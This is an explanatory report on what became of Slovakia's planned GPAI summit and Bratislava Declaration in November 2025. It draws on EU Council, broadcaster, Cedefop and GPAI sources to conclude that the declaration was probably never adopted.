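By May, Slovakia had told the other EU governments that it would host a GPAI summit in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November, in a note titled *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (Council of the EU, 2025). The first day would cover the future of AI and the computing power, energy and data it needs. The second would cover investment, safety and ways of sharing AI's benefits with developing countries. GPAI's Council was to meet during the summit, and its ministers were to adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" setting priorities for 2026. Invitations had also gone to non-members, including Indonesia, according to VOI's *Indonesia Explores Cooperation with Slovakia to Build AI Governance*.

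Accounts of the large AI conference held in Bratislava that week describe a different event, the BratislavAI Forum, which ran from 24 to 26 November. Ščepánová (2025), in *BratislavAI Forum 2025*, reported for the Slovak public broadcaster that the OECD and Slovakia's education ministry organised it. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists its three parts as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. Neither account mentions GPAI, its Council or Čorba. The high-level summit could have absorbed some of the planned GPAI programme, since the dates overlap and the OECD was involved in both.

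Ministers probably never adopted the Bratislava Declaration. The strongest evidence is the co-chairs' summary of the next known GPAI Council meeting, held in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). The co-chairs trace the partnership's progress from the New Delhi summit of July 2024 and describe its work as guided by the Belgrade Declaration. They do not mention a Bratislava Declaration, although one adopted three months earlier would have been the obvious text to cite. It is still unclear whether the Council met in Bratislava without issuing a declaration, and Slovakia does not appear to have publicly explained what happened to its plans.

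Singapore and Korea chaired the New Delhi meeting. Digital Today reported that they are the co-chairs for 2026, so Slovakia's turn had ended by then.
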